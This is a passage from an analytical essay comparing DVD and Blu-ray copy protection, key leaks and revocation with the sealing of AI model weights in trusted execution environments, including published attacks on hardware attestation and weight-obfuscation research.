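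Programs for decrypting DVDs are still in use. The VideoLAN project released a new version of its DVD decryption software in July 2026. The software tries a stored list of player keys and, if none of them works, calculates the key it needs.

Still, the law had some effect on who offered such software. Several well-known versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, leave out VideoLAN's program because they fear legal trouble, though users can easily install it. In 2009, a federal court in California stopped RealNetworks from selling a program it had developed for saving DVDs to a hard disk. So the courts could keep DVD copying out of shops and mainstream products. This matters if most people won't look any further, since CSS was only meant to stop casual users.

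### The DVD business after DeCSS

The studios would not release films on DVD without copy protection. They lost that protection less than three years after the first discs came out, but they kept releasing films on DVD. According to Kaplan, DVDs brought in about 35 percent of Warner Brothers' worldwide home video revenue in 2000, and home video made up about 40 percent of its income from distributing films, so DVDs accounted for roughly 14 percent of that income. In 2007, eight years after the leak, the studios took in about $12.5 billion from DVD sales.

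This doesn't prove that DeCSS did no damage. DVD players were becoming cheap and common during these years, so sales would have grown in any case, and they might have grown more if copying had been harder. The loss could also have come later, as internet connections improved. The two sides had disagreed about this in January 2000, though both were probably right. Wagner thought the break did not make large-scale piracy much easier at the time, while Hoy replied that well-funded pirates could use it and that the technology for sending films over the internet was developing quickly.

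But the revenue does show that an irrevocable leak need not ruin the owner. Most people kept buying or renting discs because doing so was convenient, reasonably cheap and legal, while copying took effort. A film studio can survive many small losses. This is less reassuring for an AI developer worried about theft by a competitor or misuse by a criminal, because either could do most of the harm with a single copy.

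### What a strong cipher would have changed

If CSS had used a sound cipher with 128-bit keys and nothing else had changed, neither of Stevenson's results about keys would have held. One leaked player key would not have revealed the others, and nobody could have calculated a disc key without a player key. Stevenson's PC searched 2^25 possibilities in 18 seconds, and at that speed it would have taken about 6 × 10^24 years to search 2^128. When the studios dropped Xing's key, pirates would have lost access to new films until they obtained another key.

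A decryption program written once for the real CSS could be used on every DVD that the studios would ever release. A strong cipher would have been a considerable improvement, because the program would have needed a new player key after each revocation, and somebody would have had to keep finding those keys. The spread of DeCSS to hundreds of websites would then have mattered much less, because each copy would have contained a key that no longer opened new discs.

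The other failures would have happened anyway. Johansen's group would have found a longer key in the same place in Xing's player. Wagner, whom Hoy quoted, considered it "fundamentally impossible" to secure software players against dedicated individuals, even with a well-designed system. DVD Rip would still have worked because it left the decryption to a licensed player, and old discs and decrypted films would have been no safer.

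Modern ciphers are strong enough that one licensee's leaked secret for a sealed copy of an AI model should not expose another licensee's, as long as the secrets are independent. The weak point is still the licensee's machine, as it was with Xing's player.

The studios' gain would also have depended on how quickly pirates could find the next key. The film industry later adopted a system with 128-bit keys for high-definition discs, and attackers extracted keys from its software players too. When the players' makers issued updates, Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guessed that the new keys would last about three weeks.

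## What better revocation achieved for later discs and streaming

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two high-definition disc formats that went on sale in 2006, both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its designers, who had seen what happened to CSS, chose AES, a published cipher, with 128-bit keys, which ruled out Stevenson's method of deriving other players' keys from a leaked one. They also expected leaks. In the specification, AACS LA (2019), which licenses the system, lists revoking individual compromised devices' keys among its design goals.

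Nobody broke the cipher, and revocation worked as designed when AACS LA first used it in 2007. But a commercial program could already copy the new discs by the time they reached the shops.

### Keys for two billion players

AACS has much the same layers of keys as CSS, under new names. Each player holds a set of device keys, and each disc carries a media key block, which replaces the list of encrypted disc keys on a DVD. The player combines the two to work out the disc's media key. That key unlocks the title keys, which decrypt the film.

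To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new block from which that player's device keys cannot produce the media key, and studios put this block on new discs. A revoked player finds no entry in the block that applies to it and must treat itself as revoked. The specification leaves what happens next to the manufacturer, but suggests a diagnostic code for the service technician.

This is still revocation by omission, but it can be far more precise. CSS had 409 player keys for millions of machines. AACS gives each device a 31-bit number, which allows for about 2.1 billion different sets of keys, so every player can have its own set. In Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a series of blog posts from early 2007, the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman pointed out that this makes it possible to revoke one player without disabling any others.

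A separate 16-byte entry for each possible player would have taken up about 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold. The designers needed a shorter way to address all but a few players. Cryptographers call this broadcast encryption. A sender transmits one message to a large audience, and everyone except the excluded members can decrypt it. This is harder with disc players because many never go online, so they can use only the keys they received at the factory and whatever is on the disc.

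Naor, Naor and Lotspiech solved this with the subset-difference method in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001). Bhattacherjee and Sarkar write in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm* that the method's use in AACS made it the most popular broadcast encryption scheme.

### Leaving out one player in eight

Suppose eight players, numbered 1 to 8, are grouped into four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8). The pairs form two fours (1–4 and 5–8), and the fours form the whole set. AACS LA wants to revoke player 3.

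Naor and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which each player, each pair, each group of four and the full set of eight has its own key. A player stores the keys of every group it belongs to. To revoke player 3, the disc needs three entries, which encrypt the media key for players 5–8, players 1–2 and player 4. Encrypting it for each remaining player separately would take seven, but the number of entries still grows with the number of players. With two billion players, revoking a single one would take 31 entries.

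The subset-difference method needs only one entry to revoke one player, however large the tree is. Each group of the form "everyone in this block except those in a smaller block inside it" has its own key, and one of these groups is everyone except player 3. The disc's single entry is the media key encrypted with that group's key.

Getting this key to the other seven players is difficult because nobody knew at the factory that player 3 would leak. A player belongs to about as many groups as there are players, so it cannot store a key for each. Instead, the method derives the keys from one another. AACS LA picks a random number, called a label, for the whole set and puts it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This produces a label for each of the two groups of four. Repeating the step produces labels for the pairs, and then for the single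 players. The key for "everyone except player 3" comes from player 3's label.

Each player receives the labels of the blocks next to its own path through the tournament, but none on the path. Player 6 gets the labels of 1–4, 7–8 and 5. From the label of 1–4 it can work out the label of 3–4, then that of 3, and then the key. Player 3 gets the labels of 5–8, 1–2 and 4. From these it can work out every other player's label but not its own, so it can't compute that key.

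The same arrangement repeats inside each group of four and each pair, which lets AACS LA exclude players in different parts of the tree. Player 3 therefore holds seven values: three labels for the whole set, two for its group of four, one for its pair, and a key for discs that exclude no players. The formula of Naor and colleagues gives 497 values, or about 8 kilobytes, for a player in a set of two billion.

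For *r* revoked players, a disc needs at most 2*r* − 1 entries. Small cases show how much depends on where the revoked players are:

| Revoked players | Groups that receive an entry | Entries | Maximum (2*r* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 except 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1–8 except 3–4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 8 | 1–4 except 1; 5–8 except 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–8 except 1–4; 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3 | 3 | 3 |

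Naor and colleagues state this maximum without a proof, but it is easy to check. If a line is drawn from each revoked player up to the top of the tree, the *r* lines merge into one at *r* − 1 places. Going down, each stretch of line ends either at a revoked player or at a place where lines merge, so there are at most 2*r* − 1 stretches. One entry covers all the players that branch off a given stretch, and a stretch with no such players needs no entry.

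The average is lower. AACS LA puts it at 1.28 entries per revoked player, so revoking 10,000 scattered players would add about 200 kilobytes of key data to a disc. Naor and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one for DVD-Audio discs, which had 3 megabytes set aside for such data. In that space, the earlier method could revoke about 10,000 devices, and theirs could revoke up to 250,000.

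Revoked players also gain nothing by pooling their keys. But Naor and colleagues point out that no cipher can stop someone the system has shut out from keeping the encrypted material, obtaining a valid key later, and then decrypting all of it. A pirate who finds a new player's keys can therefore open the films released while he had none, as well as the older ones.

### The test of 2007

As in 1999, the attackers started with software players. In December 2006, people began to publish keys for individual films. In February 2007, somebody calling himself Arnezami published a processing key, which in AACS belongs to one group of players. This key opened every AACS disc then on sale.

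One such key should have opened fewer discs. In a later instalment of Princeton CITP's *AACS*, Felten reported that all existing discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, of which each player could compute exactly one. AACS LA could have grouped the players differently from disc to disc. In the example with eight players, one disc might have a key for players 1–4 and another for 5–8, and the next disc a key for 1–2 and another for 3–8. A leaked key for 1–4 would then open the first disc but not the second. Felten called it a mystery that AACS LA had not done this. A reader pointed out that the designers had apparently divided the tree into 512 separate sections, which explains the number of keys but not why every disc used the same set.

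Later that month somebody published the device keys of WinDVD, a player program from InterVideo, which Corel then owned. AACS LA could revoke individual players, but the specification allows several devices to share a set of keys, and all copies of that version of WinDVD did. Revoking the set would therefore cut off every customer who used that version, much as revoking Xing's key had done.

On 6 April 2007 AACS LA announced that the makers of affected programs were reissuing them with new keys. Corel offered its customers a free update, and HD DVDs made after 23 April would not play on the old version. New keys are quick to issue, but according to Princeton CITP the work had taken months because the programmers also had to rearrange the software so that attackers could not find the new keys by repeating the same search. The studios reportedly postponed some releases to wait for the updated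 programs. The licence caused further delay because it entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*.

The first discs with the new key block, again including *The Matrix*, were due in American shops on Tuesday 22 May. Some customers got copies a few days early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked on them.

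On 17 May, however, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its program AnyDVD to copy the new discs. The company had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the published ones. After three months of preparation, the studios lost their protection against SlySoft's customers five days before the official release. On 23 May somebody posted a new processing key in a comment on the Princeton blog, so people without AnyDVD could soon copy the discs too.

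AACS LA could examine AnyDVD to find out which player SlySoft had used, and then revoke that one too. But revocation required another ninety days' notice, and mastering and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks even without it. In the meantime, SlySoft could look for its next key or use one it already had.

Michael Ayers, who chaired AACS LA's business group, argued that these were attacks on individual players, not on AACS itself. He was right, but the distinction was of limited use to a studio whose films were being copied, because a single insecure player whose keys still worked was enough to defeat the protection.

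Later rounds varied greatly in length. Dates from hobbyists' and SlySoft's online forums suggest that one key block lasted five days in April 2008, the next was broken on the day it appeared, and two from that autumn lasted about six months. The dates are rough, and a private group may have had a working key well before the public did. Still, six months is a good result compared with DVDs, where a program from 1999 or 2000 could keep opening new discs indefinitely.

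Hardware players were harder to attack, and where each had its own keys, revocation hurt only the owner of the player whose keys had leaked. But a flaw that reveals one player's keys probably reveals those of every other player of the same model, so a pirate could buy another and extract its keys too. AACS LA can keep revoking players one at a time, or it can revoke the whole model and deal with complaints from everyone who owns one.

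### How much protection is left between leaks

In one instalment of Princeton CITP's *AACS*, Felten tried to work out who would win in the long run. His model compared the revenue studios would earn if AACS were unbreakable with what they would earn if it had no effect, and he considered what share of the difference the studios could keep.

It assumes that the studios release discs at a steady rate. Protecting a disc is worth most when the disc is new, and this value then declines exponentially with a time constant of *L* days, so about 63 percent of it is gone after *L* days. A single attacker, who wants the studios to lose as much as possible, breaks into a new player every *C* days on average, with the same probability every day. The attacker can use a broken player to wipe out the remaining value of every disc already released, but AACS LA can then revoke that player to protect later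 discs.

The attacker has to decide when to strike. Just after a revocation few new discs are on sale, so using a fresh break at once would waste it. Felten found that the best strategy is to hold it back until a certain time has passed since the last revocation, and then to use it on everything. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep approximately

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

of the value of the protection. If the attacker needs 30 days to break a player and a disc's value has a time constant of 90 days, they keep 30/120, or 25 percent.

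Felten doesn't derive the formula, but it is exact for an attacker who uses each break immediately. A disc released today is safe until the next break, *T* days from now, and by then has earned 1 − e^(−*T*/*L*) of its value. The average of e^(−*T*/*L*) over all possible waiting times is *L*/(*C* + *L*), so the studios keep *C*/(*C* + *L*). A patient attacker does better, so the studios would keep at most 25 percent in this example. If he could space his attacks exactly 30 days apart, the studios would keep about 15 percent.

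Felten had no good data for either number, but he guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* months, which he called bad news for AACS. One reader thought *L* was much shorter, because no film in the top ten for DVD sales at the time had been there for more than five weeks. This objection matters a good deal, because with *L* at 21 days and *C* still at 30, the studios would keep up to 59 percent.

Another reader noted that *C* was already practically zero for DVDs. The formula therefore makes CSS worthless, yet the studios evidently still wanted it. The model leaves out the trouble of finding and using a copying program, and the law, which keeps such programs out of ordinary shops. But it also assumes that revocation takes effect at once, which overstates the benefit to the studios. In 2007 it took three months, during which every new disc was as easy to open as the old ones.

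The studios gain from revocation in this model only because they keep releasing new films. A break lets people copy the discs already on sale, but the next release starts with its protection intact. An AI developer that gives a licensee one large model gains less from revoking the key after a leak, unless it plans to supply later versions.

### Why a careful attacker publishes less

AACS LA could revoke a key only if it knew which one had leaked. Publishing device keys revealed this, but attackers could instead keep them private and publish only the title keys of particular films. They could also run a website, known as a decryption oracle, where people submitted the key data from their discs and received the title keys in return.

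The designers had a way to trace the oracle's keys. AACS LA could send the oracle fake key data that only half of all players could decrypt. Whether the oracle decrypted it would show which half its keys came from. Each repetition halves the suspects, so about 31 queries would identify one player among two billion. This is a form of traitor tracing, which means finding whose key has leaked. A real oracle might make the search harder by holding several players' keys, giving false answers, or serving only its operator's friends. Princeton CITP describes the last tactic as surprisingly effective.

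Even if AACS LA identified the player, it might prefer not to revoke it. An earlier instalment of Princeton CITP's *AACS* describes an attacker who has the device keys of one player, keeps them secret and posts the title keys of a few films each week. AACS LA infiltrates his group and learns which player he has. If it revokes the player, he no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret, so he publishes them and anyone can open every disc released so far. If it does nothing, he keeps posting title keys for a few films a week and the rest stay protected.

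Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing the device keys would cost the studios $10 million in sales of older films, the postings cost them $200,000 a week, and AACS LA expects another attacker to break a different player in 30 weeks anyway. Revocation would save $6 million and cost $10 million, so AACS LA should leave the key alone. If the postings cost $400,000 a week, revocation would save $12 million, and AACS LA should revoke the key. An attacker who understands this will keep the damage just below $333,000 a week, and his key may stay valid for a long time.

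The argument depends on older films being worth protecting. A reader objected that most of the revenue comes in the first days and weeks after release, so the studios would sacrifice the old discs and revoke. The events of 2007 do not settle this, because the attackers had already published the WinDVD keys and AACS LA lost nothing by revoking them. SlySoft's behaviour does fit the general point about secrecy, since nobody knew to revoke its key in April and the key was therefore useful in May.

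The owner of a leaked model has a similar reason to hesitate if the thief has kept the copy private. Cutting off the licensee that was the source of the leak may stop further leaks, but it might also prompt the thief to publish the copy.

### Streaming services can refuse each request

A streaming service can revoke a device's access without waiting for new discs. Before a device can play a protected film, it must request a licence containing the film's key from the service's licence server. The device identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that specifies the type of device, and the server can refuse to issue the licence.

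Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* describes how this works in PlayReady, a protection system used by Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon's Prime Video, among others. Microsoft keeps a list of revoked devices, and companies that run PlayReady servers must update their copy once a week. This is much faster than revocation on discs, which took ninety days and a new pressing. The servers also refuse revoked devices new licences for old films, although licences already stored on a device may still work.

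Revocation still hurts honest owners, because a revoked device stays revoked until somebody replaces the compromised part or Microsoft takes it off the list. Since version 4.3 of the server software, a service can ignore particular entries and continue to supply those devices. Microsoft says this may suit companies that both produce and distribute films and want more control over where their films go.

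A case from 2024 shows that a prompt refusal may achieve little. Security Explorations, a research laboratory, had obtained the certificate of a set-top box from the French television company CANAL+ and used it to demonstrate that pirates could download the company's films on a large scale. *Microsoft PlayReady WMRMECC256 Key / root key issue (attack #5)* (2024), a message that the laboratory's researcher Adam Gowdiak sent to a security mailing list, reports what happened after the certificate was revoked on 12 August.

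The certificate stopped working, but in less than an hour the researchers had their program running again with a different identity, which came from a Windows 10 computer. The CANAL+ server issued licences to it, and they could again download any film from the company's library.

The server was meant to serve CANAL+ boxes, but it accepted a Windows computer because both devices' certificates trace back to the same Microsoft key. By default, a PlayReady server does not separately check who is making a request. Security Explorations reported that Microsoft did not consider this a bug. Hundreds of millions of Windows computers have such certificates, so revoking them all is not feasible, and revoking them one at a time would not stop an attacker who can easily get another.

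This account comes from the researchers, who had an interest in showing that the problem was serious. It does not show that pirates were doing the same. SecurityWeek asked streaming companies about the laboratory's wider work on PlayReady. Only Amazon replied, saying it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the technique against Prime Video.

The fault lay in which devices the server accepted, and CANAL+ could in principle have limited these to the boxes it had supplied. An AI developer that releases keys for sealed copies of a model can do this more easily, because it may have only a few dozen licensees. Its key server can accept only the machines on a short list, instead of every machine that nobody has yet reported stolen.

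PlayReady certificates have also leaked. In the summer of 2025 somebody posted a collection of them on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website. Red Hot Cyber reported that their original source was unknown. Some were for the SL3000 security level, which relies on protected hardware and guards the highest-resolution films, and others were for the weaker SL2000, which relies on software. According to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*, Microsoft had GitHub remove the SL3000 collection and two copies of it, but did not mention the SL2000 certificates in its request, and they were still online at the end of July. Microsoft (2024) had sent GitHub a similar request about SL2000 material the previous December, so this was at least the second such leak in eight months.

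Taking down the files did not disable the certificates for anyone who had already downloaded them. Only revocation could do that, and TorrentFreak did not report whether Microsoft had revoked them. Amazon had begun suspending the accounts of people who used the certificates on Prime Video. The disc industry could not do this, because playing a disc does not require an account.

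## How weights are kept sealed at partners and on devices

A developer that installs a closed model (one whose weights it does not publish) on another organisation's computers gives up control of the hardware, as a film studio does when it sells a disc. But if the copy is sealed, the developer can still withhold the key, as a streaming service can.

### Where closed models are installed

Many copies are in the data centres of cloud companies. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rent AI chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The developer controls the software that runs the model, while the cloud company owns the servers, the chips and the cables between them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July, reports that OpenAI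 and Microsoft are working together on stronger protection for models in such data centres, as are Anthropic and Amazon. According to *CloakLM*, most models in use today run without protected hardware.

Other copies are on customers' premises. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, agreed to install some of OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. The same year, Google began offering its Gemini models on servers in customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. In both cases the customer controls physical access to the machines.

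Small models also run on consumer devices. Google's Chrome browser can download one, Gemini Nano, to the user's computer. The user has physical access to the hardware and can examine it for as long as they like.

A copy of the weights can be sealed or readable wherever it is stored. A cloud company could hold readable weights under a strict contract, and a phone could hold encrypted ones.

### From the encrypted file to the running model

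Sealing a copy properly requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read or alter. Running software in one is called confidential computing. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models) to support it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls this "a form of digital rights management for AI models", which puts it in the same category as CSS and AACS.

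Suppose a developer supplies a sealed model to a hospital. The encrypted weights can arrive by any route. The hospital's server then starts a virtual machine, a self-contained computer within the computer, inside the TEE. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the loaded software. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret built into the chip.

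The GPU produces its own report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains that the GPU makes its attestation key by combining its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware, the basic software that operates the chip. Five certificates connect this key to NVIDIA, each used to verify the next.

The developer's key server checks that both signatures are genuine and come from real chips, and that the measurements match software the developer has approved. If the hospital had changed the software to save the decrypted weights to disk, the measurement would be different and the server would not send the key. If every check passes, the server sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

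*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected throughout, including in the GPU's memory. But Jain and colleagues point out that this memory is not encrypted. The chip controls which software may read it, but the weights are stored as plaintext because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. Someone who could physically read the memory might therefore bypass the protection. They also cite earlier measurements showing that confidential computing increases delay by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

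A sealed model has an advantage over a DVD because the hospital only needs the model's answers, so the weights never have to leave the TEE. A film has to leave the player before anybody can watch it, and DVD Rip exploited this.

### How long the owner can still refuse

The developer's options shrink as the process goes on:

| Stage | What is on the licensee's machine | What the developer can refuse |
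|---|---|---|
| The file has arrived | Encrypted weights | The key |
| The machine sends its reports | Encrypted weights | The key, if a report looks wrong or the licence has ended |
| The model is running | The key and the decrypted weights, inside the TEE | The key at the next start, or the next renewal if the software requires one |
| Somebody has extracted the key | A key that opens this file anywhere | Only later versions, locked with another key |
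| Somebody has extracted the weights | A readable copy | Only later versions |

Suppose the hospital's contract ends on the 15th and its server next restarts on the 1st. If the developer sets the key server to refuse the hospital from the 15th, the model will keep running for about two more weeks, because the key and weights stay in memory until the restart. If the software had saved the key on the hospital's disk, the model could still run after the restart.

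The developer can shorten this delay to at most a day by writing the software to check for permission daily and erase the weights if it gets none. The hospital cannot remove the check without changing the measurement. Unplugging the network doesn't help either, because the model stops when permission doesn't arrive. The software does need a clock that the hospital can't turn back.

A drawback is that the model also stops if the developer's key server has a fault. A data centre with no internet connection cannot renew this way, so somebody would have to bring in each new permission by hand. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, discusses the problem for drones and medical devices. Shutting down a healthy drone or a heart monitor by mistake can do as much harm as an attack, so its maker has to decide what the device may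 keep doing while nobody can check it. A device allowed to run for thirty days without contact can take that long to revoke.

An expiry date only affects software that checks it. Revoking a sealed copy therefore works only while the trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps both the key and the weights from getting out. Oesch and colleagues warn that revocation cannot recall weights already extracted.

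### What a stolen attestation secret can do

The closest match to Xing's key is the secret a chip uses to sign its reports. This secret does not decrypt weights itself, but someone who has it can use it to get the decryption key from a key server.

A thief who has the hospital's encrypted file and the attestation secrets of its chips can forge signed reports that approved software is running inside genuine protected hardware. The key server accepts the reports and sends the key to an ordinary computer under his control, where he can decrypt the file. Xing's key let DeCSS pass for a licensed player in much the same way.

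In the autumn of 2025, researchers showed that this can happen with real hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose employer builds a network on TEEs, describes their attack, WireTap. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server with an Intel processor, they extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used the key to forge an attestation and join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and the network sent them the secret seed it gives to trusted members. That network held no AI model, but a key server for sealed weights also releases secrets on the basis of an attestation.

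A related attack, TEE.fail, followed in October and worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. The attacker must control the operating system and place a small device between a memory module and its slot. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats an estimate that this takes three minutes, while the essay gives about fifteen. The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the highest trust level. They also got GPU workloads running outside the protected environment to pass NVIDIA's attestation.

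The owner of a sealed model is still better placed than the DVD industry was. Each chip has its own secret, so blocking a stolen secret shuts out one machine instead of thousands of households. The key server is online, so the block takes effect at the next request. And if the key server accepts only a short list of machines, as CANAL+ could have done, a secret taken from a second-hand server is useless.

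But a dishonest licensee has a registered chip, and so does a thief who has broken into a licensee's data centre. The developer also has to discover the theft, because a well-forged report looks just like a real one. AACS LA had the same difficulty with SlySoft's key.

### How chip makers retire a secret

A manufacturer can't replace the secret built into chips it has already sold, so AMD derives a series of keys from one secret, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Each chip repeatedly applies a one-way function to its root secret, producing a chain of values. Older firmware receives a value far down the chain, and newer firmware receives one closer to the root.

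Suppose a flaw in version 3 of the firmware exposes its secret. The thief can apply the function once more to get the secret for version 2, but he cannot reverse it to get the one for version 4. Once AMD fixes the flaw in version 4, the stolen secret is useless against any key server that stops accepting reports from version 3. Honest owners can install the update and keep the same chip. Unlike the DVD industry, AMD doesn't need a fixed stock of spare keys.

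The scheme depends on keeping the root secret hidden, because anyone who has it can calculate the key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin used only software to obtain it from a Milan processor, the first AMD generation with this form of protection. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. This flaw is a particular problem for sealed weights, because the attack requires a kind of control over the server that its administrator already has.

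Shen and Qin told AMD about the attack in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack first has to exploit a flaw that AMD had disclosed earlier. But installing the update doesn't solve the problem. AMD introduced versioned keys so that somebody who broke old firmware could not sign reports as if the chip were running the new version, and Shen and Qin were able to sign such reports anyway. One of the remedies they propose requires changes to the hardware, which won't help chips already in use. Until there is a better fix, a cautious company running a key server could refuse Milan processors, or accept them only from operators it trusts for other reasons.

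The manufacturers do not promise fixes for physical attacks. Intel's notice on one such attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. By contrast, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announced mitigations for a flaw that someone controlling the server's software could exploit.

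This division is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from Amazon, because guards, cameras and locked cages keep most attackers away from the memory slots. It suits a model developer less well when the licensee owns the building, because the guards let in the licensee's own technicians, who are the people sealing is supposed to keep from the weights.

Intel is planning a partial remedy, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A data centre's operator would sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. If the machine's secret leaked, the operator could reset the machine, which would give it a new identity and invalidate the old statement. Forged reports under the old identity would then fail if the key server required a current statement. The system will be optional, and Intel had not released the tools for it when the essay appeared.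 The reset also leaves the same memory in the machine, so an attacker who regains access can repeat the theft.

### False reports from genuine hardware

In September 2026 two groups showed that an attacker may not need to steal a secret. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to build a device that blocks some updates to a server's memory. The memory is encrypted, but the processor cannot detect that the data is out of date, so it keeps using the old data. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device.

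On Intel's system, this allowed the researchers to read the memory of another customer's protected virtual machine. They could also start their own virtual machine, replace its measurement with that of trusted software, and have the processor sign a valid report for it. An optional stricter mode protects other customers' machines but does not prevent the false report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the team's statement that this was the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel system.

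Revoking a secret does not help here, because none has leaked. The chip is genuine and still holds its key, so the signature on the report is valid even though the report is wrong. A key server could only refuse the machine altogether, and only if the server's operator knew that somebody had tampered with the machine.

The other attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), defeats the protection on AMD servers using only software, so it needs no visit to the data centre. It lets whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. A licensee normally controls the hypervisor in its own data centre.

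Even a truthful attestation report may leave out where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) covered work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

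These were all demonstrations by researchers, and none involved a commercial developer's weights. They suggest that Schneier's 1999 doubts about tamperproof hardware still mostly hold. Breaking a modern server takes far more skill than finding a key in XingDVD, but someone with that skill and access to the machine can apparently do it for a few hundred dollars.

### Smaller devices

A phone or a drone is harder to defend than a server. Oesch and colleagues note that someone who captures one can read its storage, try its repair and testing connections, and measure its power use or radio emissions while it calculates. These measurements can reveal keys or weights even if the device never transmits them. Designers can disguise the calculations, but one group that did so reported that the product of chip area and delay rose by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4.

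Small devices also have little protected memory, so most designs put only part of the model in it and leave the rest exposed. Companies often build a private model by adjusting a public one, which weakens this protection because an attacker with the public version already knows much of what the protected part is supposed to hide. Designers should therefore protect the parts that are actually secret, even if other parts are easier to hide.

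*Tessera* (2026), a research design for small AI chips, keeps the weights encrypted in ordinary memory and decrypts them as they reach the chip. It requires a manufacturer-issued identity key unique to each device and a software check at each start. The design does not cover attacks that measure power or radio emissions. It also does not detect changes to the encrypted weights, so someone who can write to the memory could corrupt the model unnoticed.

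Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering. This revokes access quickly and without a network, but an attacker who can trigger the erasure on purpose can disable the device, which would be serious in a heart monitor.

Oesch and colleagues advise makers to assume that somebody will eventually extract something from a captured device, and to limit how useful the extracted material will be. Each device should have its own credentials. Makers could also bind each copy of the model to its hardware, so that it gives wrong results on any other device. However, researchers have worked out information about the key in one such scheme without reading the key from the device.

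### Disguising the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain and colleagues, June 2026) is meant to protect weights that run without a TEE, or that an attacker can reach despite one. The program is for servers where the developer trusts its own software but not the surrounding hardware. A neighbouring customer or a technician might copy the raw contents of a GPU's memory, where the weights normally lie in long, orderly blocks that make the model fairly easy to reconstruct.

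CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in small pages, which it can move while the model is running. The serving software keeps a map of the pages' locations, so the model's results don't change. CloakLM also fills the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer with meaningless traffic, which leaves a thief less bandwidth for copying the weights.

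The team tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In the smallest model, it reduced the share of memory ranges in consecutive places from about 91 percent to about 2 percent. In about eight hours, the researchers reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model from an ordinary copy of the memory, but with CloakLM they could not reconstruct even 64 MB. If a 64 MB piece consists of 32 pages of 2 MB each, the pages have about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, too many to try.

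The meaningless traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It also slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 35.5 seconds for the largest model. Each shuffle took roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU, but the running model did not slow measurably if the program shuffled the pages only about once every thousand steps.

These are good results with little overhead, but they cover only one way of reassembling the weights. A better method might need far fewer attempts, and a thief who has copied the scattered pages can keep working on them for years. The researchers also tested a second attack, which intercepts traffic between the computer and the GPU, but they only simulated the intercepting device. In that test, they rebuilt a small model that sorts inputs into two classes. The rebuilt model was right about 90 percent of the time without the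 disguise and about half the time with it, which is no better than guessing.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and assume that the operating system, hypervisor and drivers can be trusted. Anyone who controls these can read the map. CloakLM may therefore help OpenAI or Anthropic in a rented data centre, but it would do little against a licensee who runs the whole server. It resembles the disguises that the DVD licence required for keys in software players, except that the DVD industry gave the disguised program to the people the disguise was meant to stop.

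### A module built only for weights

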